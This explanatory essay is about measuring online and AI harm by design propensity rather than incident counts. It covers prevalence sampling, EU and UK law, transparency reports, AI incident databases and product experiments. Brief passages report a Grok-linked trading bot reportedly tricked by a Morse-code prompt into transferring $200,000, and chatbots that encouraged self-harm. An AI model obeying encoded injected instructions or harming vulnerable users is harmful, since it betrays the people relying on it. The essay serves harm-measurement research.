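# Measuring misuse at the level of system design rather than counting incidents

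## The difference between counting harmful outputs and measuring a design

Every large online platform carries some material that breaks a law or a rule, AI systems sometimes produce such material, and some people use these services to hurt others. There are two broad ways to judge how well a provider deals with this. One is to count what went wrong, such as illegal posts found, complaints received and harmful answers logged. The other is to examine the service's design and estimate how readily it allows harm the provider could have foreseen. Recent EU and UK laws tend towards the second approach, and people who test AI models face the same choice. The two approaches can rank the same pair of services in opposite orders.

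### Basic terms

Suppose a short-video app uses an algorithm to pick the clips in each user's feed and lets users send one another private messages. A *violating output* is one item that breaks a law or a rule, such as a clip promoting a fake investment fund. On other services it might be a product listing, an image or an AI answer. An *incident* is a recorded case in which a violating output or a harm occurred. If a user loses money to the fund, that harm becomes an incident when she reports it and a moderator logs the report, but not if she is too embarrassed to tell anyone.

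*Misuse* is a person's use of the service to cause harm, in this case by committing fraud. *Design* means the features, defaults, ranking rules, safeguards and procedures the provider chooses. These include whether strangers can message a new user, how many messages a day-old account may send, and how fast staff read reports. *Propensity* is how often the service, as built, produces or enables a given harm per opportunity. Each rate should state what counts as an opportunity, because frauds per million messages and frauds per thousand attempts are different rates. *Foreseeable harm* is harm a careful provider could have expected before it happened, such as fraud through a free tool for messaging strangers.

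### The arithmetic of misuse and incidents

Two multiplications connect these terms:

- Successful misuse = uses × share of uses that are misuse attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds
- Recorded incidents = successful misuse × chance of detection

Suppose two apps each carry 100 million messages a month, and one message in 10,000 is an attempt at fraud.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
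| Uses | 100 million | 100 million |
| Misuse attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 5% |
| Successful misuse | 5,000 | 500 |
| Chance of detection | 2% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 250 |

Service B has a tenth of Service A's harm but reports two and a half times as many incidents. Its propensity is 5 frauds per million messages, against 50 for Service A, yet anyone comparing the incident totals would call Service A safer. Correcting the totals requires knowing what share of frauds each service detects. Dividing Service A's 100 reported incidents by its 2% detection rate gives the true figure of 5,000, but even Service A may not know that rate, since its logs lack the cases it missed.

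Trends in incident counts mislead in the same way. If Service A hires investigators and raises detection to 50% while changing nothing else, its recorded incidents rise from 100 to 2,500, even though its users lose as much money as before. The count would fall to zero if Service A stopped looking for incidents.

Design most directly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds, for instance through a warning on messages from strangers or a cap on what new accounts can send. It also sets much of the chance of detection, through report buttons, logging and the number of reviewers. The share of uses that are attempts is partly outside the provider's control because fraudsters have their own motives, though identity checks make attempts harder. Design also affects the number of uses, since notifications and autoplay increase it. If a provider's traffic doubles and nothing else changes, the number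 of frauds doubles while the rate per message stays the same, so a propensity figure should be reported with the total number of frauds.

The model is a simplification. It treats every recorded incident as genuine and counts a fraud that a filter blocks in time as a failed attempt, not as a detected success. It also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, though fraudsters would probably move to Service A once they learned how often they succeed there. And an average success rate of 5% can hide one method that works every time, which attackers will repeat.

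The measure also has to account for severity. If the average fraud costs the victim £20 on Service A and £1,000 on Service B, the monthly losses are £100,000 and £500,000, and Service B is now the worse of the two. Adding up harms that have no common unit, such as a threat and a sexual assault, would hide more than it showed, so it is better to give a separate rate for each kind of harm and each level of seriousness.

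### Texas City and the low injury rate

Refinery engineers have faced the same problem. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board concluded in its 2007 report that BP's very low rate of personal injuries was "a misleading indicator" of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. Eight months before the disaster, the site's managers had presented a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. Yet between 2002 and 2004, the number of times hazardous material escaped from the refinery's equipment had risen from 399 to 607 a year.

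The injury rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows, so even a perfect count would not have measured the risk of an overflow. BP's version of the rate also gave a death the same weight as an injury. Incident records were incomplete too, and the site's own business plan for 2005 warned that staff were "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Of eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system, three appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. In the terms used above, the detection rate was low, and nobody knew what it was.

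Safety specialists distinguish lagging indicators from leading ones. Lagging indicators, such as counts of injuries or near misses, record failures that have already happened. Leading indicators show whether protective work is being done, for example the share of equipment inspections finished on time. The CSB recommended using both, but its findings give no reason to think leading indicators are free of the same problems. Texas City staff checked off critical start-up steps they had not performed. The closure rate for process-safety action items fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the site's process safety manager said the decline came after BP removed that measure from its bonus formula.

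The industry did change its measurements. The CSB's retrospective *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) describes a standard that sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers, two suitable for nationwide public reporting and two for use inside a plant. Since 2021 the standard has also required companies to weight events by severity. The comparison with online services is limited because fraudsters study filters and work around them, whereas refinery equipment doesn't adapt to inspections. Evidence that a safeguard passed last year's check therefore becomes outdated faster online than in a refinery.

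### From workplace safety to a duty of care

In *Online harm reduction* (2019), Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a former government policy official, argued that the UK Parliament should place a duty of care on social media companies, modelled partly on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. They likened a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, whose owner decides how it works and should answer for the reasonably foreseeable risks of those decisions. Their slogan was "system not content", meaning that a regulator would oversee the provider's systems rather than rule on individual posts.

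In Woods and Perrin's proposal, the regulator draws up a template for measuring harm. Each company measures harm on its own service, publishes the result, and then sets out a plan to reduce it. After the plan has had time to work, the company measures again. If harm has risen or stayed level, the company has to plan and act again, and the regulator may eventually take enforcement action. Woods and Perrin thought statistical sampling would be enough and rejected constant monitoring of all use.

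Sampling matters in this scheme because, if companies measured harm by adding up complaints, the cycle would penalise Service A for hiring investigators. Checking a random sample of messages or views consistently removes much of that distortion, although it will still miss harms that leave no trace in the material sampled. Woods and Perrin wanted companies to measure the incidence of "artefacts" likely to cause harm, a term they used broadly to cover types of content as well as parts of the system, such as a recommendation algorithm. On this view, measuring a design still involves counting bad outputs, but the count is used to test the system.

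In *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, Woods (2019) complained that the UK government's plans leaned too far towards notice-and-takedown, in which a provider deals with an item after someone reports it.

### Douek and Klonick on upstream decisions

In the United States, the argument took place among scholars of content moderation, the work of deciding what may stay on a platform and who sees it. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Evelyn Douek (2022) argued against treating moderation as a series of small court cases, each with a rule, a ruling and an appeal, because platforms make too many decisions too quickly for that model to work. She argued that giving users more rights of appeal therefore produces what she called "accountability theatre", and that regulators should instead look at the decisions made upstream of any single post. For example, an appeal can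 restore one wrongly deleted video, but it doesn't change the automated filter setting that deleted it along with thousands of others.

Kate Klonick, in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), agreed that moderation is a system but disputed nearly everything Douek concluded from that. She argued that the "standard picture" Douek criticised rested on eight works, several of which already described moderation in systemic terms. She also rejected the choice between reviewing cases and reviewing systems, since individual decisions are parts of the system and a proper account must include them. Her sharpest objection was to the power Douek's reforms would give a government agency. The agency would oversee annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits, and would also concern itself with the "quality" of moderation. Klonick thought it dangerous to let an agency enforce such an undefined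 standard over citizens' speech. She added that closer observation can make organisations perform for the observer and hide more, an effect that the management scholar Ethan Bernstein documented in factories.

Klonick has the stronger statistical argument about the place of individual cases, because a random sample of moderation decisions can be used to estimate how often a system errs. Appeals are much weaker evidence, because users choose which decisions to contest, and someone who never learns that a platform hid her post cannot appeal. Douek's point about remedies still holds, since correcting the sampled cases would leave the error rate unchanged. Klonick's worry about speech also applies to any measure of propensity, because someone must first define the harm being counted. When the harm consists of speech, most of the political judgment lies in that definition.

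### The three laws

The EU's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) governs online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks arising from a service's design, functioning or use. The European Commission designates these platforms and enforces their extra duties, while national authorities supervise most other services.

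The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to search engines and to services where users share content with one another. It requires providers to assess and manage the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and it states the aim of making services "safe by design". Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, scales its rules to the risk an AI system poses and adds duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. It also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but to mean risks from the capabilities of the most powerful models. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the remaining rules.

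### Harm without misuse

The arithmetic above applies only when somebody is trying to do harm, and much of the concern about the video app involves no such person. If a fourteen-year-old watches until three in the morning because each clip starts automatically when the last one ends, neither the viewer nor the people who made the clips have broken a rule, so there is no violating output to remove or attempted misuse to block. The relevant quantity is the number of users multiplied by the chance that ordinary use harms them. Estimating that chance requires comparing how people fare under different designs.

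EU and UK law both cover this kind of harm alongside misuse, though not equally. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act distinguishes between risks that stem from a service's design or functioning and risks that stem from how people use it. It requires platforms to consider severity and probability, and it covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, so a platform cannot wait for incidents before assessing a risk.

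The UK law is narrower. As enacted, the Online Safety Act requires providers of regulated services on which users share content with one another to assess the risk that people will misuse the service to commit or facilitate certain offences. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also assess features that affect how much they use it, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. But the separate duty to protect children from harmful content applies only where the danger lies in the nature of the content, "rather than the fact of its dissemination". That duty therefore does not cover a stream of harmless clips that keeps a child awake, even though the provider must assess autoplay.

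## Counts of removals, violations and incidents

Platforms publish counts of violating outputs and incidents, and someone decides what each count includes. These counts leave out harms such as a child being kept awake by autoplay.

| Measure | What goes in | Who labels it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Posts, ads or accounts the provider acted on | The provider's software and reviewers | A total per quarter or half-year |
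| Proactive rate | The same items | The provider, from its logs of user reports | The share it found before any user report |
| Prevalence | A random sample of views | The provider's reviewers or a language model | An estimated share of all views, with a margin of error |
| EU database of moderation decisions | One record per decision | The provider, mostly from fixed menus | Hundreds of millions of public records |
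| EU standardised transparency reports | Notices, removals, appeals, error rates of automated tools | The provider | A public spreadsheet, twice a year for very large platforms |
| AI incident databases | News stories and public submissions | Editors, volunteers or language models | A list of incidents |

### Removals and the proactive rate

Removal totals rise with detection effort, just as incident counts do. Meta (2026), reporting under the EU's disinformation code, says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a rise of 59%. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users that were fake rose from about 4% to 5%. Better detection or a wave of new fake accounts could have produced the larger total.

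A removal total also includes mistakes. Meta has reviewers relabel a sample of removed items to estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In between, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, all of which would have counted as enforcement.

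The proactive rate is the share of removed items that the provider found before anyone reported them. Facebook (2021) announced that its rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. That same month, internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen became public. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* recounts that they included an estimate by Facebook's researchers that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook objected and cited its prevalence figures.

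Both numbers can be true. Suppose users post 100,000 hateful items and the platform removes 4,000, of which its software found 3,880 first. The proactive rate is 97%, and 96,000 items stay up. The rate also rises when users report less. If user reports lead to 40 removals instead of 120, it reaches 99%, although the software has caught nothing more. Facebook conceded in 2021 that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta still publishes it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 159 million scam ads removed in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but no matching estimate of how many scam ads people saw.

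### Estimating prevalence

Prevalence starts from what users saw, which makes it much harder to inflate by removing more. Meta's *Prevalence* defines it as the estimated share of all content views that were views of violating content. Views matter because a post that nobody opens does less damage than one that reaches a million people. The company draws a sample of views, and reviewers label the content in each one. With *k* violating views in a random sample of *n*, the estimator is

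prevalence = *k* ÷ *n*

If a sample of 10,000 views contains five violating ones, the estimated violation rate is 0.05%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%, a sevenfold range, because the count is so small that another sample could easily have contained two or nine. For a service with 10 billion views a day, the estimate is 5 million violating views a day, with an interval from 1.6 million to 11.7 million.

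A sample with no violations doesn't show that there are none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean views in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand clean views therefore give an upper 95% limit of 0.03%. At that rate, a platform with 10 billion daily views would have 3 million violating views a day. Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence for violations that people view very rarely, including some of the most serious.

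Tighter figures are expensive. Meta uses a range of 0.18% to 0.20% as an illustration, and a simple random sample would need about 730,000 labelled views to reach that width. Halving the margin again would take four times as many. Companies reduce the cost by sampling more heavily where they expect violations and correcting for it afterwards. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day. Software scores each item for risk, and risky or widely seen items get a higher chance of selection, *q*. If *C* is the item's views that day and *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate over the sampled items is

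prevalence = Σ(*C* × *Y* ÷ *q*) ÷ Σ(*C* ÷ *q*)

Dividing by *q* corrects for the uneven sampling. If two items have equal views but one was ten times as likely to enter the sample, that one counts a tenth as much. Compared with sampling by views alone, the method made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can detect a week-on-week change of about 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so complaints are a poor substitute for measuring it. Pinterest keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can examine the method but can't see those results.

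### Labels, rules and the people exposed

The published interval covers sampling error only. When violations are rare, labelling error can be larger. Take a true prevalence of 0.05% and a labeller who catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000. Among 10,000 views the labeller will mark, on average, 4.5 real violations and 10 harmless views, and measured prevalence comes out at 0.145%, nearly three times the truth. A standard correction, with *r* for the share of violations caught and *f* for the share of harmless views flagged, is

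corrected prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.145% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05%. The correction is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If *f* were really 0.14%, the same measurement would imply a prevalence of about 0.006%. Pinterest monitors both error rates and normally leaves the headline figure uncorrected. Its staff report that in many policy areas, labelling quality and shifts in topic affect the daily number more than sampling does.

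Meta's recent reports show that the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and that bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how staff labelled the samples. The next quarter, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta gave the same explanation. If that explanation is correct, users may have seen no more nudity than before. Meta added that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. In those reports, measured nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models closing gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but the measurement method was due to change in the same period. Relabelling an old sample with the new tools would show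 how much of the fall is real.

Events outside the service also affect prevalence. Violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributed to "real world events". A regulator would be wrong to conclude from this that the design had got worse, unless the ranking system had amplified the material, and prevalence can't show whether it did.

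Rewriting the rule is the easiest way to improve a count. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views break a rule and the company then permits half of that material, prevalence drops from 0.20% to 0.10% while the feed stays the same. In 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, and it stopped proactively enforcing all but its most serious policies. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook then removed significantly fewer posts for hateful content. The totals don't show how much of the decrease came from the narrower rule and how much from less proactive enforcement. Keeping each version of a policy and periodically relabelling older samples, as Pinterest does, would help separate the two effects.

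An average over views also doesn't show who saw the material. Five million violating views could be one each for 5 million people or a hundred each for 50,000, and the second is more worrying if those 50,000 are teenagers to whom the ranking system has learned to show self-harm clips. Dobi and colleagues define a companion measure, user reach, as the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item, so it counts a person with one violating view the same as a person with a hundred. Measuring it requires sampling people first and then their views, and the paper leaves the full treatment to future work.

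Meta's prevalence sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that supply over 90% of views but leaves out private conversations, so it misses adults who solicit children in direct messages. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 660,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children, a category that Meta says can include such solicitation.

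Sampling content at two points brings a count closer to measuring a system's design. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) distinguish samples taken before moderation, which show what people tried to publish, from samples taken afterwards, which show what got through. Suppose 2% of uploads violate a rule before filtering and 0.5% of the remaining uploads do afterwards. If the filter removes few harmless items, it has stopped about three-quarters of the violations. The 0.5% prevalence alone would not show whether the filter worked well or users attempted few violations.

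### The EU database and the standardised reports

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest firms, to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" when they restrict something as illegal or against their terms. The Commission publishes these in its Transparency Database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025.

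Each statement has up to 35 fields, and the provider picks one of 17 categories, three of them residual. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the law requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark for this, and that most entries cite only a breach of the platform's terms. The statements contain only metadata, so a reader can count decisions but can't check the posts to judge whether the decisions were right.

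Since July 2025, a second set of figures has followed a common template set by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Providers report the number of government orders, user notices, measures taken on their own initiative, complaints, reversed decisions and moderators. The first reports from very large platforms on this template came out in early 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) said that people could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, and that matching categories would reveal discrepancies between the reports and the database.

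The second promise has held up better than the first. The table shows what Trujillo and colleagues found for six platforms. The last two columns both count actions that a platform took on its own initiative under its own terms, so they should agree.

| Platform | Statements per monthly EU user | Own-initiative actions in the database | Own-initiative actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
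| Pinterest | 2.00 | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 0.95 | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Facebook | 0.70 | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| YouTube (actions exclude ads) | 0.11 | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| X | 0.003 | None | 20.9 million |

Pinterest filed nearly 600 times as many statements per user as X, but that doesn't mean Pinterest carries 600 times as much violating material or that its moderators are 600 times as diligent. X files statements only for illegal content and leaves out the 20.9 million actions under its own terms that appear in its report. Its statements also have a median delay of 30.9 days. Almost all of them describe decisions taken without automation on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Because each company decides for itself what to count,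 dividing by users doesn't make the counts comparable.

The template's most promising entries are the error rates for automated tools. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct, *precision* the share of flagged items that really violate a rule, and *recall* the share of violating items that the tool flags. For user content, YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9%, precision of 86% and recall of 0.15%. Accuracy can be high when recall is this low because most videos are harmless and the tool correctly leaves them alone. In a batch of 1 million videos with 10,800 violations, a tool with that recall catches about 16 violations but still scores 98.9% for accuracy, about the same as a tool that flags nothing. An assessment of a safeguard should therefore start with recall.

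YouTube's tools may not miss nearly everything. The company reported recall of 99.96% for ads, and a gap that wide suggests it may have calculated the two figures differently. Measuring recall requires a sample that includes items the tool didn't flag. Under the template's instructions, providers have to explain their choice of indicator but don't have to use a common test set. Facebook reported recall of 52%, Instagram 73% and X 98.65%, but without a shared test those numbers don't establish that X's filters are better than Facebook's. Facebook's admission that its tools miss about half of violating content is still more useful to a regulator than the number of posts it removed.

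Very large platforms must also break these rates down by language, because a tool with 95% recall overall could miss most violations in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

### AI incident databases

No public reporting on AI systems is comparable to platform reporting, and the usual source is the news. According to Time, the crowd-sourced AI Incident Database collects press coverage and merges reports of the same event into one entry. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents from 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A separate OECD monitor had about 17,600 entries by September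 2026. It includes "hazards" as well as incidents, and one entry records a Chinese minister's warning about AI.

Reported incidents rose by 55%, from 233 to 362. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the chance of an incident being reported stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22%. If use grew by only a fifth, incidents per use rose by 29%. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the growth of use and the growth of harm separately, then compares them. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which corrects for journalists' attention to AI but doesn't measure harm per use.

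Search effort affects incident counts, as when Service A hires investigators, and its effect on the AI Incident Database was unusually clear in 2026. Of the 148 entries added between May and July, at least 15 concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026), the database's editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated election videos there led him to work backwards through local coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The preceding batch of 109 entries had also drawn on targeted searches of Balkan news, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

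Incident databases that rely on press reports, rather than on a search for cases, have the same gaps as the press coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company disclosures, acknowledges that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two opposing distortions over time. Public excitement about AI produces more reports, but individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Its authors suspect that under-reporting dominates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, none of them with the child's own account, cautions that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event for a journalist to report.

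A single database entry can cover one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which by their estimate covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. While the number of entries rose sixfold, the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, mainly because a few of the new entries were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Three others described safety tests in which the chatbot gave the dangerous answer to a tester. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a hard lower bound on the true total, but the reliability of that bound depends on what the entries record.

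### The case for counting

Counts are still useful because each removal, statement of reasons or incident entry refers to a particular thing that somebody can look up and dispute, provided the record keeps a link to it. The YouTube and X discrepancies were discovered because both companies had to submit the same totals twice. Estimates of propensity depend on more assumptions than counts do, and outsiders have fewer ways to find errors in them.

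Incident records also contain harms that a risk assessor would probably not have listed. In one entry in Atherton's roundup, a user on X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In two others, scammers reportedly sent owners of missing dogs AI-generated pictures of their pets to get them to pay fake vet bills. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, a failure that would have counted as enforcement in a tally of removals.

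A single verified theft proves that an attack works, whereas ten thousand harmless transactions by a trading bot would not rule out a failure rate of 0.03%. A verified case also changes what counts as foreseeable. After the Morse code case, a developer who gives a chatbot access to money can reasonably be expected to test it with encoded instructions before launch.

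## Experiments that compare versions of a product

A count of removals or incidents describes a service as it is. Finding out whether a feature causes harm requires comparing the service with and without it. Online companies already make such comparisons through product experiments, or A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a service. Companies mostly run these tests to learn what increases use or revenue, but the same method can measure harm.

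### The steps and the arithmetic

Suppose the short-video app is considering a new ranking rule. A test of its effect on harm has five steps:

1. Software assigns one million users at random to the current feed and another million to the new one.
2. The second group gets the new ranking rule, and everything else stays the same for both groups.
3. The company measures a harm outcome that it chose beforehand, such as the share of users who see at least one self-harm clip in a week.
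4. Analysts compare everyone in the two groups, including people who stopped opening the app.
5. Managers launch the rule, change it or drop it.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, interests and traits that nobody recorded. Both groups are also exposed to the same wars and elections and subject to the same content policy. When Meta attributed a rise in violent content to world events, a comparison of two ranking rules over the same weeks could have shown whether ranking contributed to the rise.

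Labelling errors also distort the comparison less. False alarms raise both groups' figures by about the same amount, so they mostly cancel out when analysts subtract one figure from the other. Missed cases shrink the difference. If the software catches 90% of exposed users, a true difference of 0.06 percentage points appears as about 0.054. This assumes that the software errs equally often on both feeds, which may not be true if the new feed shows more unfamiliar kinds of clip.

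Now suppose that 0.30% of users on the current feed and 0.36% on the new one see a self-harm clip during the week. The difference is 0.06 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

where *p* is each group's rate and *n* its size. That comes to about 0.008 points, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 0.044 to 0.076. If 100 million people get the new feed and the effect stays the same, some 60,000 more of them will see such a clip each week, with an interval from 44,000 to 76,000. Removal counts might not move at all, because the new rule can show the same clips to more people.

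### Limits on lost safety and lost use

Deciding whether to launch a change usually involves a trade-off, and companies often set *guardrail metrics*, which limit how far the change may worsen some measure. A few of these limits have become public through US lawsuits that accuse social media companies of harming minors. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares documents from the lawsuits with the EU risk assessments of Meta and TikTok. Both authors work at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Much of their evidence comes from plaintiffs' filings and expert reports, and the defendants say they have not had a full opportunity to present their own evidence and interpretation.

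TikTok ran A/B tests of its screen-time tools. According to the plaintiffs, its research and development chief was willing to accept a 5% drop in time spent by groups such as minors and "excessive users". If so, a tool meant to reduce use could fail its test by reducing use too much. A plaintiffs' expert reports that the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Ten minutes is 4% of the roughly four hours a day that a teenager at the 90th percentile spends on the app, but nearly 10% of the 1.74 hours that TikTok recorded for users it judged to be under 15. Whether the tools stayed within the 5% limit therefore depends on which minors the tests covered.

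According to a Meta document that the plaintiffs quote, changes to ranking were allowed to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for users in general. The difference may be innocent, since results for a smaller group are noisier and might need a wider margin. But if the limits applied to each change separately, twenty changes at the limit would together worsen safety by 4.9% for teenagers and 2.0% for users in general.

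An optional tool can greatly change how its few users behave and still barely move the average. About 1.5% of TikTok users had turned on screen-time breaks in the year to January 2025. Even if each of them cut an hour a day, average use among everyone with access to the tool would fall by less than a minute. Comparing only the people who turned it on with those who didn't would produce a larger figure, but it would lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who want breaks differ from people who don't.

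### Two sets of feed experiments

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, reports an experiment on 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Two million got randomly selected posts, while the other 6 million kept the personalised feed. Kalra counted views of "toxic" posts, using the platform's labels and a Google tool that scores abusive language to identify attacks on India's Muslim minority. The table gives average views over one month.

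| Users | Toxic posts viewed, personalised feed | Toxic posts viewed, random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exposure before the test | 38 | About 19 |
| All users | 19 | About 14 |
| Lowest exposure before the test | 10 | About 13 |

The random feed reduced average exposure to toxic material by 27%, but people who had previously seen the least saw more, because a random feed gives everyone roughly the same mixture. A company that reported only the average would hide that increase.

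Users on the random feed also viewed 14% fewer posts overall. The toxic share of what they viewed therefore fell by only about 15%, and roughly half of the reduction in toxic posts viewed came from people viewing less. Time on the app dropped by 35%. In a follow-up survey, the users with the most toxic feeds before the test reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found similar posts. The experiment measured exposure on one app well, but the effect on a person's total exposure could be much smaller.

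Researchers working with Meta ran earlier experiments around the 2020 US election. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* describes three changes they tested: removing reshared posts, showing feeds in reverse chronological order, and cutting posts from like-minded sources by a third. CSMaP, a New York University research centre, reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that the changes significantly altered what people saw but did not notably affect their political attitudes over three months. So a test that measures only changes in exposure gives weak evidence of changes in what people believe.

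### Autoplay, notifications and friend suggestions

When YouTube launched autoplay in 2015, watch time rose by 8% on desktop computers and by 4% overall, according to an internal document that Chapman and Steinberg (2026) cite in *Measuring Risk II*. They don't say whether the figures came from a randomised comparison, and the figures don't show how much of the extra viewing replaced sleep. According to slides from 2018, which the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) lists among unsealed court exhibits, autoplay could be disrupting sleep, and limiting it at night "could result in sleep savings". An experiment could test this by switching autoplay off late at night for randomly chosen users. In 2021, YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17, but made it easy for them to turn back on.

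Most of the disclosed figures on notifications and friend suggestions don't come from experiments. On Instagram, 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. started with a notification, according to an internal presentation that Chapman and Steinberg cite. Some of those teenagers would have opened the app anyway, so silencing notifications at night would probably prevent fewer than a third of the sessions. Plaintiffs also quote an internal report that attributed 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors to Facebook's "People You May Know" feature. Without the feature, some of those adults would have found children through search or groups. Withholding the suggestions from a random set of accounts would show how many of these connections the feature adds.

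TikTok tested restrictions on push notifications, but the plaintiffs say it tracked the restrictions' effect on "business metrics". Neither the court documents nor TikTok's EU risk assessments include the results.

### Long-term holdout groups

A one-week test can miss harm that builds up slowly. A *holdout group* is a small random share of users who keep the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. A company can also withhold a series of changes from the same group and measure their combined effect. If forty launches each raise exposure by a relative 0.5%, starting from a rate of 0.30%, the first adds 0.0015 percentage points, far too little to detect with a million users in each group. All forty together bring the rate to about 0.37%, and a comparison with a million-person holdout group would clearly show that increase.

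Another reason to run long comparisons is that recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees, learn from users' responses. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a temporary campaign in which a platform boosted celebrity content. Responses gathered during the campaign could still change the system's recommendations after the boost ended. Analysts who stopped measuring on the campaign's last day would miss that effect.

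Holdout groups are imperfect, too. If the old feed's software keeps learning from people who use the new one, the two versions gradually become more alike. Once evidence suggests that the old version is more dangerous, a company can hardly justify keeping people on it to get a better estimate.

### Effects that spread between users

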